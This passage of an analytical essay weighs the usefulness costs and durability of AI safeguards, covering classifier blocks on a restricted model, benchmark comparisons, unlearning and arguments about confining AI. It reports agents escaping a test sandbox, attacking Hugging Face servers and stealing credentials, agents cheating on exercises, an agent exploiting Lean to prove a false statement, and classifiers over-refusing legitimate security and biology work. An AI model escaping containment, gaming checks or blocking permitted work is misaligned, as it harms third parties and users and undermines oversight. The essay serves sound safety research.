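This gives standard errors of 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1 and 1.6 for Fable 5.1, which agrees with the range Anthropic reports. The standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 1.6²), or about 2.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0 to about 10 points. The formula treats all trials as independent, which probably overstates the error for these 66 tasks because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. The previous pair differed in the same direction, with 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable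 5.

The gap also depends on what happens after a block. Let s be the share of trials in which the safeguards intervene, M the success rate that Mythos would have had in those trials, and W the rate that the system actually achieves:

**gap = s × (M − W)**

If the system refuses outright, W is zero. If a fallback model takes over, it completes some of the tasks and the gap shrinks. According to paddo, Opus 4.8 took over on Terminal-Bench, but on two other benchmarks Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever the safeguards intervened. Those two scores therefore overstate the loss for a user whose product switches to the fallback.

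The formula also shows that a small average loss can mean a much larger loss on the affected trials. In June, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, a gap of 3.7 points. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those trials account for the whole gap, they lost an average of 3.7 / 0.209, or about 18 points. If the same share of trials switched in September, that month's 5.1-point gap would mean an average loss of about 24 points on those trials.

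### Compared with the older model

Someone who can't get Mythos can choose between Fable and an older model. The table shows how much of the newer model's improvement the safeguards took away. The June scores come from a comparison by R&D World (2026). The two SWE-bench tests measure ordinary software engineering.

| Test | Older model | Fable | Mythos | Share of improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
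| Terminal-Bench 4.0, September | 52.3 (Opus 5) | 55.8 | 60.9 | 59% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, June | 82.7 (Opus 4.8) | 84.3 | 88.0 | 70% |
| SWE-bench Pro, June | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | 80.0 | 80.3 | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, June | 88.6 (Opus 4.8) | 95.0 | 95.5 | 7% |

The Terminal-Bench percentages are very uncertain because each is one small difference divided by another, but the contrast with SWE-bench is still large. A programmer fixing ordinary bugs got nearly all of the new model's benefit, while someone doing technical work at the command line may have got less than half.

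### Outside tests

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent testers in June. One of them, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test.

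Customers could get either result, depending on the product. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Developers who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. The same classifier could therefore make little difference to a chemistry student using the app, while a developer without the fallback could lose two-fifths of the correct answers.

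Other testers found fewer blocks, but still more than Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions might suggest. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 was used as a fallback. The two groups contained different tasks, so the difference doesn't precisely measure the loss in usefulness. Benchmarks include far more advanced science than ordinary conversations do, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's.

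Over-refusal comes mostly from the classifiers, not the model's training. Anthropic tests for it by sending its models harmless requests on sensitive subjects, without the classifiers used in its products. The table compares the results with those for plainly harmful requests, with and without the standing instructions used on claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, without instructions | With instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, without instructions | With instructions |
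|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

For Fable 5.1, the instructions reduced unsafe answers from 5.3% to 0.5% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by only about a third of a percentage point. This restriction works without a view of the model's internals. However, the harmful requests in this test were single messages with no jailbreak attempt, and someone trying to get past written instructions might succeed.

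### Fewer blocks since June

Anthropic has reduced the number of blocks three times since the launch.

| Date | Change | Where Anthropic measured it | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, Fable 5 | Starting point: fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Early data on all sessions | Most biology and chemistry, and much cybersecurity |
| August, Fable 5 | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Tests across its products | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
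| September, Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity interventions per session down about 60% | Claude Code | Exploits, test attacks, searching compiled programs for flaws |
| November, Fable 5.2 | All blocks down about 55% (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) | Early tests on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork combined | Exploits, test attacks, most biology research |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also lists an 85% cut in biology interventions for September. This is probably the August improvement again, because Anthropic says it released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

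The November figures come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If cybersecurity and biology account for nearly all blocks, the overall cut of 55% means that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. Fable 5.2 blocks about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch (0.15 × 0.6) and 16% as many cybersecurity requests (0.4 × 0.4), based on multiplying the shares left after each cut. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the cuts on different products.

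Some of the reduction came from allowing more uses, such as searching source code for flaws, and some came from more accurate classifiers. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary for that level of protection, although Anthropic may not have known how to avoid them at the time.

Blocks have become rarer, but a legitimate user whose exploit writing is blocked now loses more capability. On Anthropic's browser-exploit test, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was about 80 points behind Mythos 5 in June. In September it was 89 points behind Mythos 5.1, which succeeded in 98.0% of attempts. Anthropic intends this gap to limit attackers, but it also limits professional testers who don't have approval.

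### Security workers and biologists

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO in June that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine work, including responding to break-ins, detecting attacks and basic forensics. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. One user in Anthropic's verification program still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks, according to paddo. These individual accounts don't show how common the problem is, but they are consistent with the outside tests, in which Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions.

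Users can also mistake a fallback for a worse model. In July, many believed that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group reran its tests and found that the weights were unchanged but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The clearest evidence that restrictions make AI less useful to biologists comes from Anthropic. When it loosened the safeguards in August, it wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The remaining block on toxicology also affects medicine. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

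A fallback can also make an agent less secure. In one of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, described by paddo, the system sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from that model's responses, and none from the 2,826 responses by Fable 5.1 itself. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers send the most suspicious requests to the fallback. Still, a programmer whose harmless task triggers a block may end up with an agent that is easier to trick.

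### The price of monitoring

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June because Anthropic keeps all of the model's traffic for 30 days. Those records would have included the foundation's private questions. The retention rule applied even to customers whose requests never set off a classifier, so this loss of usefulness did not come from false positives.

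Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns businesses that safety monitoring now comes close to "potential government visibility". Anthropic promises to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases and to log every time a person looks at it, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A newer option, which Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5.1* also describes, keeps the records on the customer's own systems. This should help large companies more than individuals, who seldom run such systems.

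### Who paid for the early release

Anthropic defends the broad blocking by saying it let everyone else use the model sooner, and estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so the estimate is plausible, although the export controls took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks of that time.

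*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that the realistic alternative to a restricted Fable was Opus, not Mythos. On this view, a user who got Opus 4.8 for 5% of requests and Fable for the rest was better off than one who got Opus 4.8 for all of them. This is a good argument for most users. It also applies in a limited sense to biologists, who lost nothing they already had because Opus 4.8 was still available.

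But it doesn't show that Anthropic distributed the burden of its restrictions well. Professional biologists gained very little from the new model, while programmers gained a lot. At launch, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers could join a trusted access program in the coming weeks, but it had enrolled the first participants only by late August. Faster vetting would have helped these researchers sooner without loosening the filters for everyone.

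Defenders can recover part of what they lose by using the model through products that limit what they can do with it. Any company with a Claude Enterprise contract can have Mythos 5.2 scan its code through Claude Security, even without approval for the model. Pogorelec reports that, according to Anthropic, one security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found. The tool therefore benefits enterprise customers, but it doesn't help someone who needs to test an exploit or investigate a break-in.

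### Does restriction cause the alignment tax?

Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the alignment tax, the performance lost in alignment training. The Fable and Mythos comparison can't test this because both versions have the same weights, so any performance lost in alignment training is the same for both.

A direct test would take one model and train three copies differently. The first would learn only to be helpful, the second would also learn to follow human values but without any forbidden subjects, and the third would learn both the values and the prohibitions. Let H, A and R be their respective scores on tasks unrelated to the forbidden subjects. The share of the alignment tax due to restriction is then:

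**(A − R) / (H − R)**

If the scores were, for example, 70, 69 and 66, the share would be 3/4 and the conjecture would be right. Anthropic already makes helpful-only versions of its models, so it could measure the total loss, H − R. The second copy would be harder to make, because a model that learns to judge requests well also learns to refuse some of them, so it isn't clear what alignment without restriction would look like.

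OpenAI could run a narrower test by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version that refuses less often, on mathematics or ordinary programming. The difference would give some idea of how much refusal training in one subject worsens performance in others. The comparison would be imperfect, because the extra training could affect those skills in other ways.

Siddiqui and colleagues' evidence was that models often refuse harmless requests, but the newest models do this much less often. Without its classifiers or standing instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test. If alignment training still makes that model worse, it must do so mostly in other ways, such as by weakening its answers. Restriction could still be the cause, but refusals are no longer evidence for that.

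The loss of usefulness also varies among experiments that restrict a model through training. Tamper-resistant unlearning reduced general knowledge far more than RMU did. How much of the alignment tax comes from restriction probably depends on the method and on how closely the forbidden subject is related to the skills being tested.

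## Do restrictions hold as models improve?

A restriction that makes a model less useful is worth keeping only while it keeps a capability from somebody. It can stop doing so even if nobody breaks it. A more capable model may work out for itself the knowledge its developer removed, or another developer may release an equally capable model without restrictions. A model may also become skilled enough to get past the limits around it.

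### Rebuilding what the developer removed

Even perfect removal may not keep a model from using the removed knowledge, according to Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*. They give an example with animals. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger but has to leave size and stripes, because the model needs them to recognise zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat under an invented name, and the model can reason about tigers again. With M for the original model, M′ for the unlearned one and x for a question about the removed subject:

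**M′(description + x) ≈ M(x)**

The argument also applies to a model that never saw the material, so filtering the training data doesn't avoid the problem.

The paper has no experiment, but the Deep Ignorance models support part of its argument, since they answered biology questions well once the prompt included the right abstract. In those tests, however, somebody supplied the missing facts, and in the tiger example the user already knows what a tiger is. It would be more worrying if a model could work out the removed knowledge for a user who knows only the goal. Shumailov and colleagues think a model with enough chemistry and reasoning skill could do this, and Siddiqui and colleagues also consider it possible, but neither paper measures how often it happens. A direct test would be to give filtered and unfiltered models the same tasks, with no reference texts, and check whether the performance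 gap closes as the models get larger or have more time to reason.

The risk probably depends on whether a model can check its progress. Suppose an answer takes five steps and the model guesses each one correctly one time in ten. If it can check only the finished answer, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If it can check each step before going on, it needs 50 guesses on average.

Software provides this kind of feedback. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes AI systems that write exploits and those that write proofs as running the same loop, in which a model proposes candidates and a program checks them. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts from a system that runs this loop. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a long-standing open problem, so the system can reach results that were not in its training documents.

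Removing knowledge of exploits from a strong programming model looks unlikely to work for long, because the model may be able to rediscover them. Laboratory procedures are harder to rediscover because they often depend on measurements that reasoning can't replace. Filtering should work longer for these procedures, unless the user provides the measurements or an agent finds them online.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who use unlearning still need filters on requests and answers. Siddiqui and colleagues also consider controls on the deployed system the best defence against recombined knowledge. But a filter has to recognise the subject even when a user gives it an invented name, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal that a recipe is dangerous. A user who downloads the model can also switch the filter off.

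### How long a capability stays scarce

A restriction only denies attackers the difference between the restricted model and the best one they can use freely:

**capability withheld = restricted model's success rate − best alternative's success rate**

In Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 in June, this difference was apparently zero, because every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit the bypass had yielded. Anthropic doesn't say how much its testers told the weaker models about where to look, and reproducing a known result is easier than finding it. On the harder test of writing browser exploits, Mythos 5 was about 80 points ahead of Opus 4.8, so a filter could withhold much more.

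That lead shrinks as open-weight models improve. Two comparisons by the AI Security Institute suggest that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by around half a year in hacking, although the comparisons used different models and tests. In July, GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 on three networks, less than six months after Mythos 5 came out. The lag may be longer on the hardest tasks, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete the network that GPT-6 Astra solved. It may also be quite different in biology.

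A six-month delay helps more against some harms than others. If a model at the level of Mythos 5 is enough to break into a poorly defended hospital, restricting Mythos 5 only postpones the attack. But the outcome of many attacks depends on how the attackers' models compare with the defenders'. Defenders whose models are always six months ahead can keep finding flaws first. Flaws that Project Glasswing's partners repair during those six months are useless to an attacker who later gets an equally good model.

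This advantage lasts only as long as the lag, and it requires defenders to get access quickly and install the repairs. Delay helps less when the defence takes years to build, as a new vaccine often does.

### Systems that work against their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents built on an unreleased model through hacking exercises in an isolated environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to Kang and Kim, the agents escaped, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and collected login credentials. Most of them had already cheated to get the secret string that counted as solving their exercise.

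OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The breach shows that passing such tests is weak evidence that a sandbox will hold against a model better at finding flaws than the testers were. The safeguards were off, so the breach doesn't show what a public product would do.

Philosophers had considered much stricter confinement long before. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason is that a very capable system might manipulate the people who read its answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once played a confined AI in a private chat and persuaded the person guarding it to let him out. The guard had only $20 at stake, so this is more an anecdote about persuasion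 than a test of security.

A developer could allow an AI to answer only "yes" or "no". Ten such answers can convey one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible messages, which leaves little room for manipulation but also far too little for the design of a new drug. An AI limited enough to be safe may be too limited to be useful, a dilemma Bostrom raised.

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, extends the dilemma to an AI that may talk to only one person. An AI buried in concrete is safe but useless. If it can talk to Alice, and she follows its instructions to build technology she doesn't fully understand, then it is acting through her, even if it never has to trick her. The page concludes that letting an AI affect the world in order to use it gives up the safety of confining it.

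The point about Alice is convincing, because carrying out a plan that nobody can check amounts to letting its author act. But the conclusion goes too far, because people can check some valuable results without trusting their source. The best example is a mathematical proof, since a program such as Lean can check every step. A confined system could therefore supply hundreds of useful proofs without anyone relying on its good intentions.

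Even then, somebody has to trust the checker. Kang and Kim report that AI testing revealed several flaws in Lean, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to get Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers have fixed those flaws. A proof checker is still much easier to secure than Alice's judgement. But this reply covers only work that a program can check, which excludes most of medicine and politics.

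Ordinary programmers lost almost nothing with Fable 5, so existing models are clearly useful under restrictions. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom's dilemma, which concerned machines far more intelligent than people. The website also argues that developers won't confine their AIs, because an AI with access to email and the internet earns more money, and a cautious company would lose to a more reckless one. Developers do give agents such access, so this seems a more immediate problem than whether perfect confinement is possible.

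### The computability argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that perfect confinement is mathematically impossible. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

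Now suppose that a perfect safety checker exists. Given any program R and its input D, Harm(R, D) always correctly determines whether running R on D will harm people. Take any program T with an input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I, without any contact with the outside world.
2. Do something harmful.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T finishes. Therefore:

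**Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T finishes on I**

The safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and that its input, the state of the world, could be arbitrarily complex. They conclude that no single algorithm can decide in every case whether to let such a machine act.

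The proof is sound, but it concerns methods that must work for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that engineers need to predict only the particular programs they build. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints one sentence and stops is harmless.

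Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but consider such restrictions unworkable for a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that developers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. However, many of today's agents can use a command line to start any program on the machine.

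Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Such a rate would more than satisfy a developer. The theorem rules out certainty across all programs, but it gives no reason to expect frequent errors on the programs people use.

One of their examples, the busy beaver problem, has since turned out better than they expected. The problem asks how long a simple machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. No general procedure can answer this for every number of states, and in 2021 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. General methods dealt with all but 13,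 which needed individual proofs.

This shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, but that even those cases can be hard. A five-state machine has only ten rules, compared with a language model's billions of weights, yet the final project took volunteers about two years and built on decades of earlier work. Some six-state machines already lead to questions that Blanchard and colleagues believe are mathematically hard.

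### Proving a limit for one design

A developer doesn't have to prove anything about the model to prove a limit on what it can do. Suppose an agent may spend at most $50. Ordinary software keeps a running total, s, which starts at 0, and approves a payment of c dollars only if:

**s + c ≤ 50**

It then adds c to s. The total starts below the limit, and no approved payment can take it above the limit, so it never exceeds $50, however many payments the agent requests. Mathematicians call "s is at most 50" an invariant because it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The proof doesn't depend on which model is used, so it still holds for a more capable one.

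*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar design for answers. A second program, the judge, checks each answer, and the system replaces any that fail with a default answer the judge accepts. Every answer the system gives then passes the judge's check, whatever the model wrote. But a judge that recognises harm is much harder to write than a program that adds up payments.

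This design also requires the model to finish its answer. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it always finishes generating a limited number of tokens, but an agent that calls it repeatedly might run forever. Capping the number of turns prevents this. Melo and colleagues note that a developer could then, in principle, check every possible input, but there are far too many to check in practice. If each token takes 16 bits, there are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

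Kang and Kim list four ways a proof of safety can still mislead. The program that checked the proof may be flawed, or the mathematical theory behind it may be inconsistent. The formal definition of safety may leave out something that matters. The system in use may also differ from the one in the proof. In the spending example, the agent might find a way to pay that bypasses the software keeping the total. This last problem seems the most serious for sandboxes, because OpenAI's agents left theirs by a route that its controls didn't cover. A more capable model can't invalidate a correct proof, but it can be better at finding such gaps.

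Another difficulty is that AI systems change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a safety certification automatically lasts only for a narrow AI that has stopped changing in relevant ways. It adds that every method of containment gives up generality, fast checking or an exact guarantee. Its result about change relies on the same kind of theorem as Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, so it also does not rule out proofs about a particular design. The spending limit still holds after any change to the model, but it guarantees very little, since an agent can do a lot of damage for $50.

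### Where transparency would help

The computability argument applies even to a fully transparent system, because the perfect checker in the proof already receives the whole program. Transparency could still help with particular systems. The volunteers settled the five-state machines by working out how the machines behaved, and someone who understood a model equally well might find an invariant that nobody could see from its answers. Researchers do not yet understand large language models nearly that well.

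A view of a system's internals would help most with systems that work against their limits. Bostrom's content tripwire depends on such a view, and an alarm that detected an agent's plan to leave its sandbox could stop the agent before it found a gap in it. The alarm would still have to work on models that nobody had studied before, including ones that might learn to hide their plans.

Seeing a model's internals could help developers detect when it rediscovers forbidden knowledge, but not prevent it. If the model represents a dangerous subject in the same way under any name, a probe could detect when it starts to assemble a forbidden answer from harmless facts. This doesn't yet work reliably, since Google's probe missed over 40% of attacks that a language model had reworded. Developers also couldn't remove the harmless facts, because the model needs them for other work.

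Transparency does nothing to keep a capability scarce. However well Anthropic understands Mythos 5, people can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro.
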